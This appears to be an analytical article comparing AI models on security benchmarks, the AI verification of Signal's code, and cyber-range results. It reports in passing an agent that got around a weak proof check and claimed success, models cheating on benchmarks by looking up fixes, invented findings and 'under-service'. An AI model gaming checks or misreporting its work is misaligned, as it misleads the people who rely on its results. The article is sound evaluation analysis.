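A benchmark for repairs also has to reject patches that remove the flaw by breaking the program. Collinear's launch announcement covers only incomplete fixes, but a smaller, unrelated test called *cve bench* shows how a grader can check for both. It uses 20 real vulnerabilities from 18 Python projects. After the agent finishes, the grader runs hidden security tests on the repaired program, and the agent fails if any test fails. The grader then runs the project's own tests to check that everything that worked before still works.

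Tests like these can only catch problems their writers thought of. They also don't show whether a maintainer would accept the patch, which depends on whether other programmers can understand it and whether it slows the program down.

### A lead of three tasks

The scores come from Collinear's launch and from two tables that Google DeepMind published.

| Model | Test and source | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
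| Claude Fable 5 | CWE-bench, Collinear AI, September | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | CWE-bench, Google DeepMind, October | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CWE-bench, Google DeepMind, October | 67.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | CWE-bench, Google DeepMind, October | 68.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | CWE-bench, Google DeepMind, October | 68.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | CWE-bench, Google DeepMind, October | 71.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | CWE-Bench v2, Google DeepMind, November | 66.0% |
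| Claude Opus 5.5 | CWE-Bench v2, Google DeepMind, November | 67.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | CWE-Bench v2, Google DeepMind, November | 70.7% |

With 100 tasks, each point is one task, so Carbon's three-point lead over Astra could easily be luck. The lead depends only on the tasks where one model succeeded and the other failed. If there were 15 such tasks and each was equally likely to go to either model, Carbon would win nine or more about three times in ten. Even if Carbon fixed everything Astra did and three more flaws, the chance of it winning all three by luck would be one in eight. Carbon's 13-point lead over Fable 5.1 is much harder to explain by luck.

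Carbon also improved less on Argon in this test than in the other two, gaining 3 points compared with 4.8 on SEC-bench Pro and 12.8 on ExploitGym. Defenders might have preferred the largest gain to be in this test, because attackers have little use for a model that writes good patches.

The field advanced quickly. When Collinear launched the benchmark, no agent repaired more than half of the flaws. The tested models had together solved 82 of the tasks, and none had solved the other 18. Eight weeks later, Carbon alone solved 71. Some of that rise may come from different harnesses or settings, since Collinear ran the September tests and Google doesn't explain in its table how the later ones were run.

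Cost matters too, since a company may have thousands of flaws to fix. In Collinear's September results, no model both scored higher and cost less than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google hasn't given a cost per fix for Carbon, so a defender can't tell whether its higher score is worth paying for.

Google's November table has scores for CWE-Bench v2 but doesn't include Carbon or explain what changed. Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model with a score on both versions, and it got almost the same result on each. The versions may be equally hard, and Neon may be about as good at repairs as Carbon, but one model's scores are weak evidence for this. If the new version replaced some tasks with others that happened to suit Opus equally well, Carbon's score could still differ by several points.

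The decimals in 70.7% and 67.1% suggest that the test did change, because a single run through 100 tasks, with full credit or none for each, can produce only whole percentages. The new version probably has a different number of tasks or averages several runs. Until someone runs Carbon on v2, there is no good way to rank it against Neon at fixing flaws.

### Twice as secure and ten times better

Pogorelec reported that Carbon's success rate at generating secure code was more than twice Argon's, a Google claim based on the company's own tests. Writing secure code is a different skill from repair, which starts from a known flaw, because an agent writing a new feature has to avoid mistakes that nobody has pointed out.

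If Carbon's success rate was more than double Argon's, Argon must have failed more than half the time, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The claim is otherwise consistent with a wide range of rates. Argon could have succeeded 5% of the time and Carbon 11%, in which case both would be poor at writing secure code. Or the rates could have been 45% and 95%, which would make Carbon very good at it.

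The second claim comes from Google's Chrome team, which found Carbon more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than another lab's large frontier model. If this is a ratio of success rates, both rates could be low or Carbon's could be high. For example, Carbon might fix 20% of bugs and the other model 2%, or Carbon might fix 90% and the other model 9%. Out of 100 bugs, Carbon would fix 18 more than the other model in the first case and 81 more in the second.

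A ratio is also unstable when the smaller number is tiny. If Carbon produced ten good fixes and the rival produced one, one more from the rival would cut the ratio from ten to five. The Chrome team may have tested enough bugs to avoid this problem, but Google didn't say how many it tested.

On CWE-bench, Carbon fixed about 1.2 times as many flaws as Fable 5.1, the weakest model in Google's table. The tenfold gap in the Chrome team's test therefore suggests that the test was very different from CWE-bench, that it set a much higher standard for a fix, or that the rival was an older model. The rival may also have refused tasks, as refusals had already kept newer Anthropic models out of Google's July comparison on Chrome's code.

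The Chrome team has a practical reason to choose the best tool, because its engineers have to maintain the code. They may also judge the quality of a fix better than an automated grader does. But outsiders can't check a result from an unpublished test against an unnamed rival.

*SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, is one public test of secure coding. It has 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests. The tasks reconstruct situations in which human programmers originally introduced a vulnerability, and give AI agents the same work. This makes it possible to compare agents with people, which the team says earlier benchmarks couldn't do fairly. Google's table has no score for Carbon on this test.

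### How a proof differs from a test

A program can pass thousands of tests and still have a flaw that none of them triggers. Formal verification can rule out such flaws. People write a mathematical statement of a property the program should have, and then they or a machine prove that the program always has it.

For the pool, the statement could be that the visits left on a pass plus the swims taken never exceed ten. A new pass has ten visits and no swims. The total falls to nine when the machine deducts a visit and returns to ten when the swimmer walks through. Pressing cancel after the swim brings it to eleven, so the statement is false for the original machine. It is also false for the patched machine, because of the swimmer who waits for the gate to shut.

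Now suppose the button refunds each deduction once, only before the gate opens, and keeps the gate shut. It can then only raise the total from nine to ten. Every other action also leaves the total at ten or below, so the statement holds for any sequence of actions, including ones the staff would never think to test.

The proof still depends on assumptions, such as that only one person walks through each time the gate opens. A friend who squeezes in behind would break the rule without touching the button. The staff could also choose the wrong statement to prove. If they proved only that a pass never holds more than ten visits, even the original machine would meet that requirement, because the trick restores a visit without taking the pass above ten.

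Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes it as a fundamental limitation that no proof can guarantee that the formal statement matches what people meant. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives examples from a study in which AI agents wrote security software and proved it correct. One piece of encryption software passed its proof even though it worked for only one of its possible settings. In another case, the agent got around a weak check and reported success.

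### What Carbon's agents proved about Signal

On 10 November 2026, the day Google opened Carbon to the public, Google DeepMind announced that it had formally verified core parts of libsignal, Signal's own implementation of its encryption protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system it used, which has the same name as the paper. One agent helps people write the formal statements, and a team of other agents looks for proofs. The agents write in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A small program at Lean's core checks every step and rejects any false argument a model invents.

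The proofs cover the two main parts of a private conversation between two people. PQXDH lets their devices agree on a first secret key, with protection against future quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the agents proved ten theorems about these parts. One establishes forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if someone steals a key later. Another establishes post-compromise security, which makes a conversation private again after an attacker temporarily gains access to a device. Other guarantees concern the secrecy of the first key and the authenticity of messages.

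Some of the proofs are symbolic and others computational. A symbolic proof assumes the encryption itself can't be broken and checks whether an attacker could get around it by intercepting, replaying or altering messages. A computational proof, which is closer to real cryptography, models the attacker as a program with limited computing power and shows that the attacker's chance of success is negligible.

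EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs apply to attackers with ordinary computers. The first key's protection against a future quantum attacker depends on a symbolic proof.

Researchers had already proved a good deal about Signal's design. In *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) analyzed the key-changing procedure that came before the Triple Ratchet, including what happens when messages arrive out of order. But programmers can make mistakes when they turn a sound design into code. Their choices can also protect users from flaws in the design: *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol* reports flaws in the written specification that attackers couldn't exploit in the Signal app because of how its programmers had implemented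 it.

Google DeepMind checked the machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, so the check also covers errors that a compiler could introduce when it translates the programmers' code. This required a mathematical description of what each instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor design that most phones use. Chaudhuri and colleagues say the proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

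### How much people did

The project took four weeks. Researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Carbon then wrote the proofs. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, put the output at more than three million lines, while the technical paper gives about 6.5 million.

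A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) asked who would read all of the proofs. Nobody needs to if the checker works, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that contain the security statements and the description of the processor. Those lines are 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but an error in them could make a valid proof meaningless.

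The agents also audited the work and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. If that means 1% of the proof code, it is roughly 65,000 lines. That is far less than reading everything, but still a lot of expert work for one part of one messaging app.

Google told *Wired* that the method also takes a lot of computing power, but didn't give a price. For a comparable project, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI agents cost a few dollars per line of program code verified. At $3 a line, a 10,000-line program would cost $30,000 to verify. The libsignal proofs go down to machine code and cover the security of a whole protocol, so their cost per line may be quite different.

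That project used Claude Opus 4.6 for most of its proofs, so Carbon isn't the only model that can do this work. In August, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) described another AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses for some of its encryption. Google DeepMind's project is more ambitious than either, but it doesn't show whether Carbon is better at proofs than its rivals, because nobody has published another model's results on the same task.

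### Did the work find any flaws?

The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they examined, but that alone doesn't show that the system can recognize insecure code. To test this, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into separate copies of the program, and the agents proved that each copy was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the program secure, which could happen because the agents weren't good enough. Still, two known bugs are too few to estimate how many unknown ones the system would catch.

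Where the proofs apply and their assumptions hold, they rule out every attack that would break the stated guarantee, an assurance ExploitGym can't give defenders.

The team verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal, not the Signal apps for Android and iPhone. It expects the results to apply to the apps if they run the same code unchanged. The proofs don't cover group chats, accounts used on several devices, or attacks that work by measuring a device's timing or power use. They also assume that the basic encryption methods are sound. WhatsApp uses Signal's protocol but has its own software, so the proofs don't apply to it directly.

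The proofs also leave out key generation. A faulty change to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, once made keys guessable on computers running the Debian operating system. The proofs don't rule out a similar mistake in Signal, and an attacker who could guess the keys could read messages even if everything else worked.

Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work increased his confidence in the code's privacy protections. Google DeepMind has published the proofs, so other experts can run the checker and look for mistakes in the statements. This makes the project much easier to verify than the Chrome team's tenfold claim.

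The team did not change libsignal's code, so the project provides little evidence of how well Carbon writes patches. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind suggests combining formal verification with CodeMender. An agent could then prove that its patch closes every route to a flaw, including routes like the one that three of the four agents missed on CWE-bench.

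## How far can the scores in Google's table be compared?

Carbon's lead on ExploitGym is too large to be luck, but luck could explain its leads on SEC-bench Pro and CWE-bench. The comparison is also uncertain because Google's table doesn't show who ran each security test, which harness they used, or whether the rivals worked without guardrails as Carbon did.

### Who ran the tests?

Two of the 17 rows in Google DeepMind's October table are marked "(AA)", which may indicate the source of their scores. It appears to stand for Artificial Analysis, the independent firm behind the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists how many tasks each of its tests contains, how often the firm repeats them and how it grades the answers. The three security rows have no such mark and don't give the harness, the number of attempts or the effort setting, which controls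 how much a model thinks before it answers.

Google has explained its methods for earlier models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, that model normally got one attempt per task, and Google averaged several runs on small benchmarks. Most scores for competing models were reported by their makers, at the maximum thinking setting where available. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) identifies, test by test, which scores Google computed itself and which it took from public leaderboards. The same details for Carbon's security tests would settle much of the uncertainty. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries as late as 5 November 2026, includes a card for Argon but none for Carbon.

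If Google followed its earlier practice, the rivals' security scores mostly came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym fits this, since OpenAI's launch results include the same figure. Companies have good reason to choose settings that suit their own models, so self-reported scores probably don't understate the rivals' abilities. Differences in settings can still favor one side. In July, for example, Google DeepMind compared rivals' self-reported CyberGym scores with those of its own CodeMender agent, which could call the model up to five times for each report.

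Allowing more attempts can raise a score substantially. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 96% chance in 30. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts in its security tests and Anthropic allowed 30, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

The harness can even change which model scores higher. In Google's November table, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.2 Sol on the coding test SWE-sweep by 10.1% to 8.3% when each ran in its maker's own harness. In a shared harness, Sol won by 11.6% to 3.6%.

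The five CWE-bench scores do not appear to be averages of several runs. All five are whole numbers, which is what a single run through 100 tasks would produce. If each score were an average of three runs, all five would be whole numbers by chance only about once in 243 times. CWE-bench would benefit most from averaging because it is the smallest of the three tests.

Neither Astra's 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro nor Carbon's score fits a single run through the 344 tasks, which is a small sign that the two models were tested under similar rules.

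### Testing without guardrails

Pogorelec reported that Google said it ran the three evaluations without guardrails. Google may have switched off the external filters that check requests and answers, or it may have tested a "helpful-only" version of Carbon, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests. The Future of Life Institute found that some companies had used helpful-only models to test for dangerous abilities. If Google only switched off the filters, Carbon may have refused some tasks, and its scores would then understate its ability.

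Google also doesn't say whether the rival models were tested with as few restrictions as Gemini. Astra and Opus 5.5 almost certainly weren't fully restricted on ExploitGym, because each solved more than a third of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 had produced no exploits with OpenAI's standard filters on.

The two models may still have refused some tasks, but refusals would have to be very common to explain Carbon's lead. Astra needed about 111 more successes to match Carbon. If it would have solved the tasks it refused at the same rate as the ones it attempted, it would have had to refuse about 203 of the 898 tasks, or 23%, to lose that many. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused 4%.

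Claude Fable 5.1's score is harder to compare. Anthropic launched the Fable line with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, so a tester who can't switch them off measures a mixture of two models. Fable 5.1 scored 58.0% on CWE-bench, the lowest result in Google's table. If the safeguards had sent a quarter of the tasks to a model that fixes 40% of flaws, Fable 5.1 would have fixed 64% of the tasks it handled itself, and its score would understate its ability by six points.

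Those figures are invented, and a request to repair code is less likely to set off safeguards than a request to attack it. Google's table doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 was tested with its safeguards on. If it was, part of Carbon's 13-point lead comes from those safeguards rather than from greater ability.

Testers often need a company's help to get around this problem. ExploitGym measured Claude Mythos Preview with help from Anthropic. Google, a competitor, may not have had the same access to Anthropic's newest models.

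### The missing scores

Google's table compares five models on three security tests, but three of the 15 possible scores are missing. Neither of Anthropic's two models has a SEC-bench Pro score, and one of them, Fable 5.1, also has no ExploitGym score. Anthropic's models therefore lack three of their six possible security scores, but only two of their 28 possible scores in the rest of the table.

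This pattern suggests that the cause relates to security tests in particular. Anthropic may not have published those scores, in which case Google had none to copy. Or Google may have tried to run the models and gotten too many refusals. SEC-bench Pro can be run on Anthropic's models, since its team tested Claude Opus 4.6 in May, but Google's November table has no SEC-bench Pro score for Opus 5.5.

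The most important missing score is Opus 5.5's on SEC-bench Pro. Without it, Carbon's first place there shows only that it beat one competing model, GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 probably wouldn't have won, since it trailed Carbon by 20 points on ExploitGym and by four on CWE-bench. But exploiting a flaw and finding one are different skills, and Carbon's lead over Astra was small enough that another strong competitor could have changed the ranking.

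Fable 5.1's missing scores probably matter less, because it scored below Opus 5.5 in all 13 rows where Google lists both models. However, its safeguards could have lowered its CWE-bench score.

### Could the leads be luck?

A benchmark is a sample of the flaws a model could be tested on. Another 344 flaws from the same programs would be easier for some models and harder for others, so every score would shift a little. The standard error estimates the typical size of that shift. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

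Carbon solved 88.2% of SEC-bench Pro, so its standard error is √(0.882 × 0.118 / 344), or about 1.7 percentage points. Astra's is 1.9 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(1.7² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points. Carbon's lead of 2.8 points is barely larger than that. A common rule of thumb is to rule out luck only when a lead is at least twice its standard error.

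This calculation treats the models as if they took different sets of tasks. If they took the same set, the error may be smaller, because only tasks that one model solved and the other didn't affect the gap. The gap's standard error is then roughly the square root of the number of those tasks, divided by the total number of tasks.

Suppose Carbon and Astra had different results on 20 of the 344 tasks, with Carbon solving 15 of those and Astra five. The standard error would be about 1.3 points, and Carbon's lead would be more than twice as large. If they instead had different results on 60 tasks, with Carbon solving 35 and Astra 25, Carbon would still lead by ten tasks, but the standard error would be about 2.3 points, and luck would again be a reasonable explanation for the lead.

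Google's table doesn't include the task-by-task results needed to choose between these cases, but an earlier pair of models gives a rough idea. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 35 of SEC-bench Pro's 104 tasks from Firefox's JavaScript engine. Two models with the same scores but unrelated strengths would have disagreed on about 49. The overlap reduced the standard error by about a sixth. The same reduction for Carbon and Astra would bring it from 2.6 points to about 2.2, still too large to rule out luck.

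The table below applies both methods to Carbon's lead over Astra on each test. It uses 344 tasks for SEC-bench Pro, 898 for ExploitGym and 100 for CWE-bench, and assumes each model ran each test once. The last column gives the range of standard errors possible given the two models' scores, from the fewest possible disagreements between them to the most.

| Test | Carbon's lead | Standard error if the scores were independent | Possible standard error on shared tasks |
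|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 2.8 points | 2.6 points | 0.9 to 2.8 points |
| ExploitGym | 12.4 points | 2.3 points | 1.2 to 3.3 points |
| CWE-bench | 3.0 points | 6.5 points | 1.7 to 7.8 points |

Carbon's lead on ExploitGym is too large for luck in the choice of tasks to explain. Under the first method, it is more than five times the standard error. It would still be almost four times the standard error if Carbon and Astra had never solved the same task, which would make their results differ on the most tasks.

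On CWE-bench, by contrast, even the smallest possible standard error is more than half of Carbon's lead, so the benchmark is too small to separate models three points apart. The task-by-task results would make a difference only on SEC-bench Pro.

Two models with similar scores may still differ in ability, especially when both scores are close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how this misled people earlier in 2026. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly at their limit, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Newer tests, including ExploitGym, revealed the difference. Carbon and Astra may likewise be further apart at finding flaws than their SEC-bench Pro scores suggest.

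Standard errors also don't account for unequal test conditions. If Carbon had more time or a better harness than Astra on ExploitGym, testing both on thousands of extra tasks would shrink the standard errors without removing that advantage.

### Had the models already seen the answers?

A model that saw test material during training may remember an answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare it to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym are exposed to contamination because they use real flaws with public fixes. CWE-bench is probably less exposed, because remembering a fix isn't enough to solve its tasks.

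Contamination distorts a comparison when it helps one model more than another. A newer model may have trained on more recent web pages, including discussions of the benchmarks. That could make progress since May, when SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym both came out, look larger than it is. Contamination is less likely to explain a gap between Carbon and Astra, because both models are recent.

Carbon may have an advantage on tasks drawn from V8, which Google develops. V8 supplies 30% of the tasks on SEC-bench Pro and 21% of those on ExploitGym. Carbon's training data could have included internal records, which no other company has, of how Google's engineers investigated and fixed the flaws in those tasks. Google could test this possibility by publishing separate scores for each program. If Carbon has this advantage, its lead should be larger on V8 than on the Linux kernel.

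Testers can reduce contamination by using newer vulnerabilities. Vals AI, an independent testing company, uses ones that it collected after the period covered by the original CyberGym tasks. This helps only for a while, because later models can train on those vulnerabilities too. Vals AI also runs all the models in the same harness, so differences between harnesses don't affect the comparison.

Another approach is to keep the questions secret. This used to require one side to trust the other. Either the evaluators gave their questions to the company, which might then use them to improve its model, or the company gave the evaluators the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are among a company's most valuable secrets. Contracts and promises not to record the questions reduced the risk, but outsiders couldn't easily check that everyone had kept to them.

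On 27 August 2026, Google announced a pilot of what it calls double-blind evaluation. The model answers the questions inside a sealed computing environment on Google Cloud. Cryptographic checks let both sides verify that the evaluators can't see the model's weights and that Google can't see the questions. Google's partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. Isaac and colleagues say the method is especially valuable for sensitive evaluations such as those in cybersecurity.

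The pilot tested a Gemini Flash Lite model, so it provides no evidence about Carbon's scores. The method also can't remove anything a model has already learned. Running SEC-bench Pro in the sealed environment would achieve little, because the software flaws it tests models on are already public. The environment would be more useful with undisclosed flaws, like the ones in Chrome that Google used in July to test 3.5 Flash Cyber. An outside group could then test Carbon and its rivals on the same flaws without giving any company the questions.

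### Cheating and invented findings

A model can also score points by cheating during the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Carbon's rate of attempted cheating was 0.4% and its rate of successful cheating was 0%. Both rates were lower than before, but Pogorelec's report doesn't give the earlier figures.

A rate of 0.4% could mean one attempt to cheat in 250 runs. If testers saw no successful cheating in 250 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. These figures also depend on how well the testers recognize cheating, since any they missed would count as a legitimate success.

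Terminal-Bench measures coding, so a low cheating rate there doesn't guarantee that Carbon solved the security tasks honestly. Models can cheat on security benchmarks in other ways, such as by looking up published fixes, as they did in early runs of SEC-bench Pro. Google's table doesn't give a cheating rate for any of the security tests. The November table reports "cheating adjusted accuracy" for Terminal-Bench 4.1, and a similar adjustment would make the security scores easier to trust.

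Mistakes in a benchmark can have the same effect as cheating. *Recall, not reasoning*, by the security company Endor Labs, describes a benchmark in which leaked files and faulty grading distorted the results. The grader sometimes counted how many tests a repaired program failed without checking which ones. It accepted a repair to Pillow, a Python image library, as secure because only two tests failed and it allowed three failures for ordinary tests, although the only security test had failed. Endor Labs revised one score on the benchmark from 23.5% to 14.5%. A correction of that size would be enough to reverse Carbon's lead on CWE-bench or SEC-bench Pro.

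Carbon makes unsupported claims about half as often as Argon, but this has little bearing on their SEC-bench Pro or ExploitGym scores, because a model can't earn a point on either benchmark just by claiming to have found or exploited a flaw. The improvement matters more for a maintainer who reads Carbon's written reports. Google's comparison doesn't show how often either model invents findings. Out of every 100 findings, Argon might invent 20 and Carbon about ten, or Argon might invent two and Carbon one.

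While Carbon was doing real coding work with Google's teams, alerts about serious behavior that went against its instructions fell by almost 80%, according to Pogorelec. Google also reported a 29% reduction in what it calls "under-service", which seems to mean doing less than the user asked. This helps in security work, where a model might check half of a program and report that it found nothing. But Google compared Carbon only with its own earlier model, so the figures don't show whether Carbon is more reliable than Astra or Opus 5.5.

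## How do rival models do on security tests outside Google's table?

OpenAI and Anthropic have strong results on several security tests that Google's table leaves out. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Carbon has no public score on either test. It does have a score on ExploitGym, where OpenAI's figures make Carbon's lead look more solid.

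### A perfect score on ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, May 2026) covers 41 flaws in V8. It divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 steps to see how far each model gets, whereas most security benchmarks mark an exploit only as a success or a failure. The first steps are reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. Next, the model has to gain some control inside V8's sandbox, which stops a flaw in V8 from affecting the rest of the browser, and then escape the sandbox. At the last step, V8 runs code of the model's choosing, which in a browser is like taking over a whole tab.

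For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call. V8 runs with its normal protections on. Software does all the grading and uses new random values for each check, so a model can't pass by repeating an earlier answer.

In May, the eight publicly available models could usually crash V8 but almost never took full control of it. GPT-5.5 took full control using one flaw, and only in OpenAI's own harness. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, did so with 18 of the 41 flaws.

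Less than four months later, Astra reached the maximum score. OpenAI published most of the scores below when it launched Astra, and Carbon's score comes from Google's table. The "newer flaws" column shows scores on a second version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitBench, newer flaws | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | – | 22.0% |
| Claude Mythos (listed as Fable 5) | – | – | 28.4% |
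| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos (listed as Fable 5.1) | – | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 54.8% |

Astra's 100% and 42.4% are both scores for turning known flaws into exploits, but the two tests differ in ways that may explain the gap. ExploitBench is harder in one way, because the usual ExploitGym setup switches off the target's protections. But ExploitBench gives the model the patch, which reveals the cause of the flaw, while ExploitGym normally withholds it. ExploitBench's flaws are also all in one program, so a model may be able to reuse much of what worked on the previous flaw. ExploitGym's tasks come from V8, the Linux kernel and 161 other projects.

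The two tests may also have different maximum achievable scores. Astra's result shows that a model can exploit every flaw in ExploitBench, but some of ExploitGym's 898 tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls ExploitGym's hardest tasks "difficult or impossible".

Memory could also have helped Astra. The flaws used in ExploitBench had public fixes, and at least one also had public working exploits. OpenAI was worried about this, so it built the second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on that version.

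Some of that drop probably has other causes. The newer version also requires models to exploit official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI says some of the 20 flaws may not allow full control. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% is low partly because the model ran out of turns, and it reached 11.5% under looser limits. Astra also discovered and used two zero-days during the test, which can't have come from its training data.

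Astra's 39.0% score is a better guide than its 100% score to how it would do on a browser flaw disclosed next month. A Carbon score on the original ExploitBench would now be of limited use, because Carbon could at best tie with Astra. The newer version would be more informative, but OpenAI built it for internal use.

### What OpenAI's figures add to the ExploitGym comparison

Google's table has no ExploitGym score for Claude Fable 5.1 and leaves out the Mythos models. OpenAI's table lists 30.4% for Fable 5.1 and 28.4% for Fable 5. According to a footnote, both scores come from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. The higher score is 24 points below Carbon's, so the versions in OpenAI's table probably would not have beaten Carbon.

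The same table helps show whether Astra had a fair chance. ExploitGym limits models by time, so a score can depend on how quickly a company's servers respond. Lee and Brumley point out that some models took about eight times as many turns as others within the same two hours in the original ExploitGym tests. OpenAI removed the time limit for Astra and Sol, although it says both models are fast enough for this to make little difference. It also reported each model's best score at any effort setting.

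Google and OpenAI list the same scores for Astra on ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro in their tables. If Google copied those scores, a tight time limit on Astra can't explain Carbon's 12-point lead on ExploitGym, and the lead may be understated if Google limited Carbon's time. A different harness or more attempts per task could still explain part of the lead. OpenAI's table has no CWE-bench score, so Astra's 68.0% on that test must have come from somewhere else.

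OpenAI also tested models on SRE-Bench, which requires them to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Google's three benchmarks don't test this skill, which defenders need when they analyze commercial software and malware. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. Carbon has no published score on SRE-Bench.

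### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

"Critical" is the highest rating in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it gave Astra the rating, its first for any model. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

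A model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days of every severity level in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them without human help.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry out the whole attack.

OpenAI based its decision on benchmarks and on tests led by security experts. In the expert tests, Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system. OpenAI doesn't say how many targets the experts tried, so it is hard to judge how well these successes meet the requirement for "many" systems.

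The security company Irregular found a clearer limit in tests it ran in cooperation with OpenAI, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its main benchmark, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". Irregular set the categories by predicting how difficult each challenge would be, which may be why Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

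During the tests, Astra found and exploited zero-days in a widely used database system and in a browser's JavaScript engine. One of the browser's main protections was switched off, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over the browser in normal use. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular's result suggests that success against the best-protected systems was still far from routine in September. It doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, whose experts may have chosen different targets or given the model more guidance.

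Irregular has published no FrontierCyber score for Carbon. Google judges its models by its own threshold, so Carbon's lack of a "Critical" rating from OpenAI is not evidence of how capable it is.

### Breaking into a whole network

All three security tests in Google's table deal with one flaw at a time, but a real attacker often has to get through a series of computers and recover when a plan fails. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help.

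In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended company network called The Last Ones. The institute had deliberately built a way into it. The institute then made harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the results for the hardest one so far.

Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

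| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long, but many headlines used the fastest run's figures.

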